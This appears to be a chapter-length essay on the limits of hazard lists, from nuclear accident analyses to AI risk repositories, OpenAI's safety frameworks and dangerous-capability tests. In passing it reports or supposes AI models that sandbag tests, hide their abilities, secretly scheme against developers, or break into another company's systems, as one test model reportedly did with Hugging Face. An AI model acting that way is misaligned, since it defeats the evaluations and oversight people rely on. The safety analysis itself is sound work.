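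It is hard to judge from accidents how complete a hazard analysis was, partly because serious accidents are rare and partly because they are a biased sample of hazards. Suppose a plant has 100 equally dangerous hazards and its engineers list 90. They install safeguards that prevent 95% of the accidents the listed hazards would have caused. For every 10 accidents from unlisted hazards, there will then be 4.5 from listed ones. An investigator who reads the accident reports will find that 69% of the accidents had causes missing from the analysis. The investigator may conclude that the analysis was nearly useless, although it covered 90% of the hazards and the resulting safeguards prevented most of the accidents that would otherwise have happened.

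The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because engineers at a plant that has had no accidents in ten years have none to compare with their list. An investigator who already knows that a valve stuck may also decide that a heading such as "loss of coolant" covered it, even though nobody who read that heading beforehand would have thought of the valve.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

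The best-known comparison of an analysis with a later accident comes from American nuclear power. In 1975 the US government published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear plants. The engineer Norman Rasmussen directed the study, and his team examined two reactors in detail. They used fault trees together with event trees, which start from an initial failure and branch according to whether each safeguard works. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

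Until then, regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. The study found that small leaks, interruptions to normal operation and human errors contributed more to the risk, so it had already expanded the list of hazards that people took seriously.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's approach but couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The group was confident, however, that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It held that nobody can draw mathematically complete event trees and fault trees, and that an analyst can only try to show, with reasonable assurance, that whatever is missing adds little to the risk. The group complained that regulators and researchers were giving too little attention to small leaks and human errors, which the study had found to be important. In January 1979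 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, announced that it no longer considered the study's overall estimate of risk reliable.

Two months later, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at one of the Three Mile Island reactors in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument misled them into thinking that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, and about half of the core melted.

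The 1975 study had listed most of the parts of the Three Mile Island accident, but not the full path to a melted core. Its event trees included a relief valve that fails to close after an interruption, and the small leak that follows. Its human errors included staff leaving valves in the wrong position, but it largely left out operators who misread the state of the plant and turn down a safety system that is working. The reactor at Three Mile Island also came from a different manufacturer than the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed, and its relief valve opened much more often.

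This makes it hard to count the accident as simply a hit or a miss. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate judged from the study's own figures that the country should have expected an accident like this one within the about 400 reactor-years it had accumulated. A reader who took the study seriously would have worried about small leaks, but someone who used it as a checklist could have had every listed safeguard in place and still not have prepared the operators for what they saw.

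### Learning from near-accidents

The path missing from the study had already occurred almost in full in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by the same manufacturer. The same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and after about twenty minutes somebody realised what had happened and closed a backup valve. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that the same mistake could be dangerous another time, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island.

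The Lewis group had recommended analysing such events with the study's methods. After 1979 the regulator did this routinely, in a programme for accident precursors. Its analysts take an event that did no serious harm and calculate how likely it was to damage the core. For example, if operators would overlook a stuck valve one time in 100, and the remaining safeguards would then fail one time in 50, the analysts give the event a 1 in 5,000 chance of damaging the core.

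The first results, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979. They implied a rate of severe core damage tens of times higher than the study's estimate, though the industry disputed the calculation and Three Mile Island accounted for much of the total.

Near-accidents are far more common than accidents, so analysts can use them to add a missing path to the list before it does serious harm. They still need the failure probabilities of the other safeguards, which come from the same kind of model that missed the path. A hazard that leads to catastrophe in one step, such as a bottle of old ether that explodes when somebody unscrews the cap, produces no near-accidents to learn from.

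### Known and unknown omissions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, now has detailed guidance on the uncertainties in a risk analysis, in a document called NUREG-1855 that it revised in 2017. The guidance separates randomness, such as whether a pump fails today, from gaps in what the analysts know. It divides those gaps into three:

- parameter uncertainty, about a number such as the pump's failure rate
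- model uncertainty, about how to represent something when experts don't agree on one way
- completeness uncertainty, about contributors to the risk that the analysis leaves out

Engineers can give a range for an uncertain number and repeat an analysis with a different model. The guidance on completeness first separates omissions the analysts know about from those they don't. Analysts may knowingly leave out earthquakes because the plant has no earthquake analysis, or leave out accidents that occur while the reactor is shut down. They may also lack a method for analyzing a contributor, or consider it too small to be worth analyzing. In the warehouse, the known omissions would be the hazards that the officer ruled out, left unresolved or placed out of scope, while the peroxides belong with the unknown omissions.

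The boundary between known and unknown omissions is less clear in practice. The guidance's examples of known omissions include the effects of ageing and of how a company is organised, which experts know about but can't agree how to model. They also include phenomena that analysts left out because "their potential existence has not been recognized". Omissions of this type are known to occur, but the analysts at a particular plant don't know which phenomena they have missed.

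When an analysis has a known omission, the NRC lets the plant's owner either extend the analysis or show with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that the missing item doesn't matter. If the officer never analysed lightning, the insurer could assume that any strike would destroy the whole warehouse, and look up how often lightning strikes a building of that size. If that is once in 50,000 years, the risk is at most 0.002% a year. This is below the break-even point of about 0.01% for even the largest loss he was considering, so he needn't find out what lightning would really do.

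This kind of bounding analysis takes little work and is often convincing, but according to the guidance, it works only for known omissions. The insurer can't look up how often an unnamed hazard occurs, and if he assumed the worst about everything unnamed, he would refuse every building. For unknown omissions, the NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

### Protection against causes nobody listed

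A safety margin is the difference between what a structure can withstand and what its designers expect it to face. Nuclear engineers combine margins with defence in depth, several layers of protection that should each limit the harm if the others fail. Many of these protections work against a kind of harm whatever its cause. A thick building around a reactor holds in radioactive gas whether it escaped because of a broken pipe, a stuck valve or something nobody has thought of.

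The containment building at Three Mile Island protected people from an accident that its designers had not planned for. They had chosen its strength mainly with a listed hazard in mind, the rupture of a large pipe. On the afternoon of the accident, hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside the building and raised the pressure to about half of what they had allowed for. The building held, and although some radioactive gas escaped by other routes, most of the radioactive material stayed inside.

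A list of hazards can help reveal the limits of a margin. The designers still had to choose a strength for the building, and they based it on the worst accident they had considered. If an unlisted cause had produced three times the pressure, the building might have failed. A margin therefore protects against unlisted causes only when their effects are of the same kind as those of the listed causes and no worse. For example, extra strength against pressure doesn't help if the gas escapes through an open pipe.

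Layers also protect less than they seem to if one cause can defeat several of them. In March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around cables. Cables for safety systems that were supposed to back each other up ran close together, and the fire disabled the emergency core cooling of one reactor. The operators managed to cool the reactor with other equipment. If three layers each fail independently one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. If a fire that occurs one time in 1,000 disables all three, the true figure is about a thousand times higher, and an analyst who never considered the fire would have no reason to doubt the lower figure.

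The warehouse owner could build the solvent store away from the offices, with a strong wall between them. That would protect the office staff from an explosion of ether peroxides even if nobody on the site had heard of these compounds, provided that the old ether bottles were in the store and not in a cupboard near the offices.

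## What AI risk lists and company safety frameworks leave out

People who list the risks of artificial intelligence have written many lists, though they have had fewer accidents to learn from than nuclear engineers. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several other institutions gathered 43 of these lists into a database called the AI Risk Repository. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, they went through more than 17,000 records to find the lists, extracted over 700 risks, and sorted them into 23 subdomains such as "false or misleading information".

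On average, a list covered 34% of the subdomains. Nearly a quarter of the lists covered less than 20%, and the most comprehensive covered 70%. Unfair discrimination was in 63% of the lists, competition between developers in 12%, and the welfare and rights of AI systems in 2%.

We can treat these percentages as rough detection powers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some risk is real, then finds that a list doesn't mention it. With a detection power of 0.34, the probability falls only to about 14%. For a risk listed as often as discrimination, it would fall to about 8%, and for one listed as rarely as AI welfare, it would hardly change. The real detection powers may be lower, because the researchers could count only subdomains that appeared in at least one list. But a low percentage often reflects a list's scope rather than an oversight, since many authors never meant to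 cover everything. Someone writing about bias in hiring software, for example, has no reason to mention weapons.

### Many new entries, one new category

The repository has grown quickly since then. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives approximate figures for each version:

| Version | Lists added | Entries added | Entries per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
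| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database now holds over 1,700 risks from 74 lists but has only 24 subdomains. The new subdomain is "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or passing on each other's failures.

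The number of entries keeps growing, but this means little because the database records what each source lists, so the same risk can enter many times under different names. The number of subdomains is more interesting, and the Good-Turing formula gives a rough forecast of its growth. The first 43 lists covered about eight subdomains each, or about 336 mentions in total. Only one list (2%) included AI welfare. If no other subdomain appeared only once, the chance that the next mention would belong to a new subdomain was about 1/336, or 0.3%. At the same rate, the 31 lists added since then would contain about 240 mentions, so we would expect about 0.7 new subdomains, and the researchers added one.

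That is weaker evidence that the categories are nearly complete than it looks, because the researchers drew up the subdomains themselves, building on two earlier classifications, and they decide whether a new entry fits. The subdomain for dangerous capabilities already covers deception, weapons, persuasion, hacking, AI development and systems that copy themselves. Like the heading "fire" on the warehouse list, it is so broad that a risk nobody had thought of in 2024 could go into it without changing the count.

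The December 2025 version contains a slightly better test, because two of its new sources started from real incidents, one from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI and the other from 135 with chatbots. The repository already had 24 subdomains when it held 65 lists, so these incidents fitted the existing headings. The headings therefore seem to cover most kinds of reported harm that AI has already caused. For harms that haven't happened yet, the repository depends on 74 groups of authors, many of whom have presumably read each other's work.

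### What companies promise to look for

AI companies also write their own lists, and these have more influence on which models they release. A company's safety framework names the severe risks the company tracks and sets out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored every company on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

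Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks was 16%. This part covered how companies classify known risks, search for unknown ones, and work out the steps from a risk to a harm. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to find previously unidentified risks. They concentrated on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and described no process for detecting anything else. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 47% for identifying risks.

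Stelling and colleagues think this gap matters more in AI than elsewhere. Older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but some harms from AI could be too large or too permanent to learn from. Capabilities may also improve faster than safeguards, and a model might hide what it can do.

The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and scoring involves judgement. The criteria are based on a standard from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on the study, so a company that disagrees with SaferAI about good risk management will score badly for that reason alone.

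The most important limit is that a framework shows what a company has promised to do, not what it does. A company might search hard for new hazards without promising to, or promise to search and never do it. A near-zero score therefore doesn't prove that nobody at the company is looking, and reading it that way repeats the insurer's mistake.

Economists' models of disclosure, which assume that disclosure is free, imply that a company that had searched for a hazard would say so, and that its silence therefore counts against it. But under a California law known as SB-53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to leave real practices out of its framework.

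### OpenAI's list from 2023 to 2026

Several versions of one company's framework are public, so we can follow what happened to a commitment to look for unknown risks. OpenAI (2023), the developer of ChatGPT, published the first version as a draft in December 2023. It tracked four categories of catastrophic risk:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN)
- persuasion
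- model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research

OpenAI described this list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and created a workstream for "unknown unknowns". Its Preparedness team had to watch for new kinds of risk, make the case for adding them to the framework, and cover this work in a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and an internal safety group.

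OpenAI thought a short list might be enough because it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. For example, a system that escaped human control would need to be able to act on its own, whatever it did next. A tripwire for that ability can catch a harm that nobody has listed. But tripwires miss harms that don't depend on any of the tracked capabilities, and the people choosing them could consider only the catastrophes they had imagined.

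Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), appeared in April 2025. OpenAI now stated its belief that only "a limited number" of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm, and it would track a capability only if the risk met five criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A hazard that fails it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | someone can identify a causal path to severe harm | one whose path nobody has worked out |
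| Measurable | tests can closely track the potential for harm | one that nobody knows how to test for |
| Severe | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | one that kills 500 people |
| Net new | people could not cause it with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost | one that people could already cause without AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible remedy | one that builds up slowly and that people could reverse |

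The three categories that passed were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed five others in a new group called Research Categories, for which it would develop threat models and tests. These included sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and the ability to undermine safeguards.

Nuclear and radiological threats also moved to the research group. OpenAI explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, and that a weapon also requires materials that are hard to get. It did not claim that a nuclear attack would do little harm. Nuclear risks are missing from the three tracked categories in large part because they are harder to measure, but a reader who sees only those categories could easily conclude that OpenAI considers nuclear risks less serious than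 cyberattacks.

The workstream for unknown unknowns is missing from the main text of version 2. OpenAI still promised a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research and outside experts, as well as periodic reviews of the tracked categories. The Research Categories also give some attention to hazards that aren't ready for the main list. But someone has already named each of those categories, and no team has the stated job of finding others. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the changes, explains where the company would now handle persuasion but doesn't mention the workstream. OpenAI may have continued the work under another name, stopped it, or decided that the general review was enough. Stelling and colleagues complain about this kind of change because outsiders who get no explanation can't tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment.

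*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by an outside critic, praises version 2 for its more sensible structure and its greater attention to models that might act against the company's intentions during internal use. The critic still concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

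In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI promises to reassess the document at least once a year and to consider new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Those reviews might reveal a new hazard, but the document has no workstream for unknown risks either. Judging by this document, the gap that Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 remained in 2026.

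OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had found that its Astra model might have reached the highest threshold for cyber capability, and that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

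The rewritten framework doesn't appear to have been public by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development, which may well be part of a new framework. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether the workstream for unknown unknowns will return.

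### Persuasion

Persuasion was on OpenAI's risk list in 2023, was no longer on it in 2025, and was on a different OpenAI list in 2026. The risk didn't disappear and return with these changes, so persuasion is a good test of what readers can infer when a list omits a risk.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which concern a specific definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It didn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed. The company said it would continue to prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and would investigate influence operations.

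Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), published a day after the change, reported in its headline that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. This is partly fair, since OpenAI had decided that persuasion fell outside its definition of severe harm. But a company might leave a risk out of its framework because it thinks that the risk doesn't exist, that nobody can measure it well, that it would kill fewer than thousands of people, or that another department should deal with it. OpenAI's explanation best fits the last two, and it would have little reason to keep investigating the risk if it thought there was none.

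Critics disputed that society could deal with the problem. In 2023 OpenAI had defined "critical" persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and it is hard to see what social response would protect people from that. Critics also argued that a preparedness framework exists to make a company track risks long before they become serious. The framework's thresholds apply before a model is released, while the misuse monitoring that OpenAI could say it was still doing finds harm afterward.

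In several experiments, AI systems have changed people's minds at least as well as human persuaders did, so researchers can measure some kinds of persuasion. The experiments don't show that persuasion could cause thousands of deaths, so OpenAI could accept their results without changing its view of the severity.

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised not to release a model that was above "medium" for persuasion after safeguards. "Medium" meant about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a typical person, and "high" meant as persuasive as someone who can change a whole country's views. If a model persuaded people better than experts did, someone at OpenAI would have had to judge whether it had reached "high". The Preparedness Framework no longer requires that judgement, because persuasion has been taken off the list.

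OpenAI brought manipulation back in the Frontier Governance Framework but defined no risk tiers for it, while cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control each got three. It called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeated that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it. A reader who checks only the categories will find manipulation listed, but OpenAI sets no level of manipulative ability at which it would hold a model back.

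### A list with a duty to look further

The four categories in the Frontier Governance Framework match the ones the European Union requires. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to follow a structured process to identify any other systemic risks their models might pose.

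A company can't drop manipulation because it finds the subject hard to measure, since manipulation is on the required list. It also has a duty to look for hazards beyond the four listed, so it can't excuse missing one by saying it wasn't on the list.

A company's duty to look for other risks is harder to enforce than its duty to assess the listed ones. A regulator can check in a few minutes whether a company has assessed cyber offence. If the company reports no fifth risk, the regulator can't easily tell whether it searched well and found nothing, searched badly, or hardly searched. OpenAI's public summary states that the company has "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, but it lists only the four required categories and no candidates that the company considered and rejected. The EU's AI Office may receive more detail, but anyone relying on the public summary has the same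 difficulty as the insurer with the ten-item inventory.

A company could publish a list of the risks it considered and ruled out, with a sentence or two about each, so that readers could distinguish them from risks it never considered. The Swiss waste store's safety case lacked such a record.

### Triggers that need no hazard list

Regulators and companies can also decide when to be careful without naming any hazard. The usual trigger is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major breakthrough in algorithms.

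A compute threshold applies to a model whether its danger lies in biology, hacking or something nobody has thought of, but it determines only when the model is tested. When a model crossed OpenAI's threshold in 2023, staff would have tested it for the four categories on the list, so they could still have missed a fifth kind of danger.

Compute has also become a worse measure of what a model can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute, a fixed compute threshold will miss models it would once have caught.

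In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If q₁, q₂, …, qₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

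log-perplexity = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ) / n

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on internal OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training. A later model reached about 0.76 and began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual here, the three models gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

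Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". He therefore proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. One example would be a successor to the tools that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

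A developer who expects unknown capabilities can't write tests for them, but can still agree to stop at a certain point, which is a sensible response to an incomplete list. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and proposes that the conditions for passing the first limit should concern how well people can monitor a model. Monitoring doesn't depend on a complete list of hazards the way capability tests do, although the monitor still has to recognise bad behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no figure or date for the first limit.

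Perplexity has a blind spot of its own. It measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what developers add afterwards. According to thezvi, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. During that time, the company's models improved mainly because of later training and because they learned to reason at length before answering. A limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have registered those three years of progress. (The figures may not fully correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, so the flat stretch could be partly an artefact.)

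Developers also divide text into tokens differently, which makes it hard to compare companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one developer splits it into 30% more tokens. The total in the formula stays the same while n rises by 30%, so a log-perplexity of 0.91 becomes 0.70. The second model would appear to be at the edge of Pachocki's danger zone instead of at GPT-4's level, even though it predicts no better. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a naive limit would treat the two companies very differently. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on a common text that none of them had used in training.

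A low perplexity score doesn't guarantee correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues mathematically that a less accurate model can get a better score than a more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is. Pachocki concedes several weaknesses in his own post, including that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks.

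That last weakness is the most serious one for decisions about safeguards. If a test shows that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer knows what to block and which experts to call. If the log-perplexity falls to 0.70, the developer learns only that something may have changed. It can then respond only with measures that work against many hazards at once, such as delaying the model, watching it more closely, or cutting it off from the internet, which OpenAI now says it does when training its most advanced models. Each of these measures has drawbacks, even when the new model turns out to have no dangerous ability.

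### Why a company might keep its list short

Good tests take a lot of expert time. OpenAI's framework allows for laboratory studies and for outside experts who try to make a model misbehave. A team with 40 weeks of expert time a year could spend ten weeks on each of four categories, but less than two on each of the repository's 24 subdomains. Two weeks may be enough to write a paragraph about a risk, but probably not to find out whether a model can plan an attack. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, saying that separate categories let it use specialists and design safeguards for each one.

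A fixed list also helps people hold a company to its commitments. Fortune could report the removal of persuasion within a day because persuasion had been a named category with written thresholds. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a company gradually putting less effort into looking for unknown unknowns.

Naming a risk category can also lead a company to act. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on Astra because the model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and in September it confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. A general promise to watch for emerging risks would have been easier to interpret in the company's favour.

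These are good reasons to limit how many hazards a company tests for, but not how many it mentions. In 2025, OpenAI used one paragraph to explain that it doesn't track nuclear weapons, why it doesn't, and what it does instead. Similar paragraphs on other excluded hazards would need no new tests and would take a company perhaps a few days to write.

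## What a passed dangerous-capability test shows, and hazards that tests missed

When a company has decided which hazards to track, it tests its models for them. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a well-protected computer. A model passes by failing the tasks, and the developer then has a reason to release it. Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

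| Premise | Concerns | It would be false if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The threat models cover every way the model could cause serious harm | the list | the model could cause a harm that nobody described |
| 2. A model that could carry out one of these threats could also do the test tasks | measurement | the model could cause the harm without the skill that the tasks test |
| 3. The testers drew out the model's full ability | measurement | better instructions or tools would improve its results |
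| 4. The model failed the tasks | measurement | somebody made a mistake in the scoring |

The developer concludes from these premises that the model can't cause serious harm. Premises 2 to 4 show only that it can't carry out the threats on the list, whether the list has two threats or two hundred. The conclusion about safety also depends on premise 1, which the insurer assumed when he checked ten safeguards.

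Suppose a developer is 70% confident in premise 1 and 95% confident in each of the others, and that the four are independent. The probability that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.95³, or about 60%. Perfect measurement would raise it only to 70%. Leaving the tests as they are and raising confidence in the list to 90% would bring it to 77%. (The model may be harmless even if a premise is false, so these figures are lower limits on the chance that it is safe.)

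### Who could justify the premises?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) contains an early statement of these assumptions and assesses each one according to who would cause the harm. If people might misuse the AI system, testers can ask experts how attackers work and may be able to find every route an attacker would find, though this is harder if the attacker is a government. But an AI system acting on its own may notice a route that no human has noticed.

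The second premise, that the harm requires the tested skill, has a similar difficulty. A burglar who can't pick locks can still break a window. Barnett and Thiergart think experts might justify this premise for human attackers, but they are unsure how anyone could do so for an AI system that works in inhuman ways. They also doubt that testers can yet show they have found everything an autonomous system can do, since the system might do badly on purpose or have abilities that only an unfamiliar technique would reveal.

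Companies also try to predict their next model's abilities by testing for precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and the gap between the two is wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Suppose a company tests after every doubling of training compute. If the precursor appears after a 20% increase and the dangerous ability after an 80% increase, the company will find both at the next test.

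Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. They say that if a developer can't justify its assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions from the results beyond the specific tests. They would also stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. Given their doubts about autonomous systems, this would probably rule out any high-risk system whose developer relied on tests to show that it couldn't cause harm by itself. People who think unlisted catastrophes are unlikely will find that too restrictive, but they could still accept the first half of the proposal, since publishing a list of assumptions takes little effort.

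### Inability arguments in safety cases

Safety researchers call this reasoning an inability argument, because its conclusion is that a system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that divides the claim into several "red lines" and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them, though the paper doesn't claim such a case would be sufficient. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out a more detailed version for cyberattacks.

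Each threat model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a novice without technical training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The tasks are exercises in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer must show that the model doesn't raise the novice to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, so the testers also need to know how well novices and apprentices do without it.

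One of the two ways Goemans and colleagues deal with an incomplete list is to tell developers to test at least the easiest attacks. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones, whether or not anyone has listed them. This is a good way to cover many attacks with a short list, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. A model that is poor at simple attacks and unexpectedly good at a complicated one would pass the tests.

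Goemans and colleagues then divide all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, where "novel" means anything that isn't conventional. This covers every attack, but "novel" is a catch-all, like the safety officer's "anything else", and nobody can write a test for it. For novel attacks, the developer must watch what happens after release, revise the safety case when something new appears, and be ready to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm might occur before the developer can respond, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has let people download the model, it can't withdraw it at all.

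The template's measurement premises also depend on lists. According to the template, a model might do worse on a test than it could because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model underperformed deliberately. The template leaves it as "an assumption unsupported by evidence" that these are the only important reasons, and that it has identified every relevant aspect of the tasks. Neither claim is true by definition, so a developer could have a complete list of threats and still be wrong about one of them because its list of testing problems was too short.

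*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a gap of this kind in an argument about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. The argument was that a system couldn't cause such harm without stealth and awareness of its own situation, but it didn't prove that every route to the harm requires those two abilities. The full safety case fixed this by examining each route separately and adding controls. This is an improvement, but the argument now depends on the list of routes being complete.

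### What an incomplete risk estimate is good for

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to calculate the risks of AI. The paper notes that general-purpose systems can fail in new ways that "defy traditional closed-world assumptions". Any analysis has to select a few scenarios, and no objective criteria exist for deciding when the selection is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established classifications of attacks, and it is worse for loss of control, which has no comparable history.

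Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates may be lower bounds. Suppose a company won't release a model that has more than a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. It analyses three separate scenarios and estimates their probabilities at 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%, a total of 0.6%. A fourth scenario that it hasn't analysed could still put the model over the limit. But if the three added up to 1.2%, the company could refuse to release the model without looking for a fourth, provided its estimates were sound.

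The workshop participants also wanted developers to record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it. The people who maintain a risk estimate could then see which assumptions to recheck when a stronger model or a new kind of attack appears. This adds to Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, because an assumption that was reasonable when a company published it may be false six months later.

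*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) would similarly require anyone who relies on a test to limit their conclusions to what the evidence supports and to consider what information is missing. The paper warns that filling in a documentation checklist is no substitute for this reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the safety work behind GPT-6 Astra. Its main finding, that Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, is the opposite of an inability argument. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

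Finding that a model can do something dangerous requires far fewer assumptions than finding that it is safe. Testers who see the dangerous behavior don't need to have drawn out the model's full ability or listed every other danger.

OpenAI also took precautions before it was certain. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 7 August the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, although it then knew only that the model might have reached the Critical level. Until it could confirm the level, OpenAI treated the ability as present because it hadn't shown that the ability was absent. This is a sensible way to handle doubts about measurement, and much less disruptive than stopping all development, but a company can do it only for an ability that it has named.

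Outside the cybersecurity category, the overview calls Astra the most capable model OpenAI has ever broadly deployed. That is a reason to expect hazards that earlier models didn't have, but it doesn't identify any. Some of the new protections may help anyway. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. The refusal training helps only with listed hazards, but the monitoring might catch unlisted ones.

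### Looking for hazards without a list

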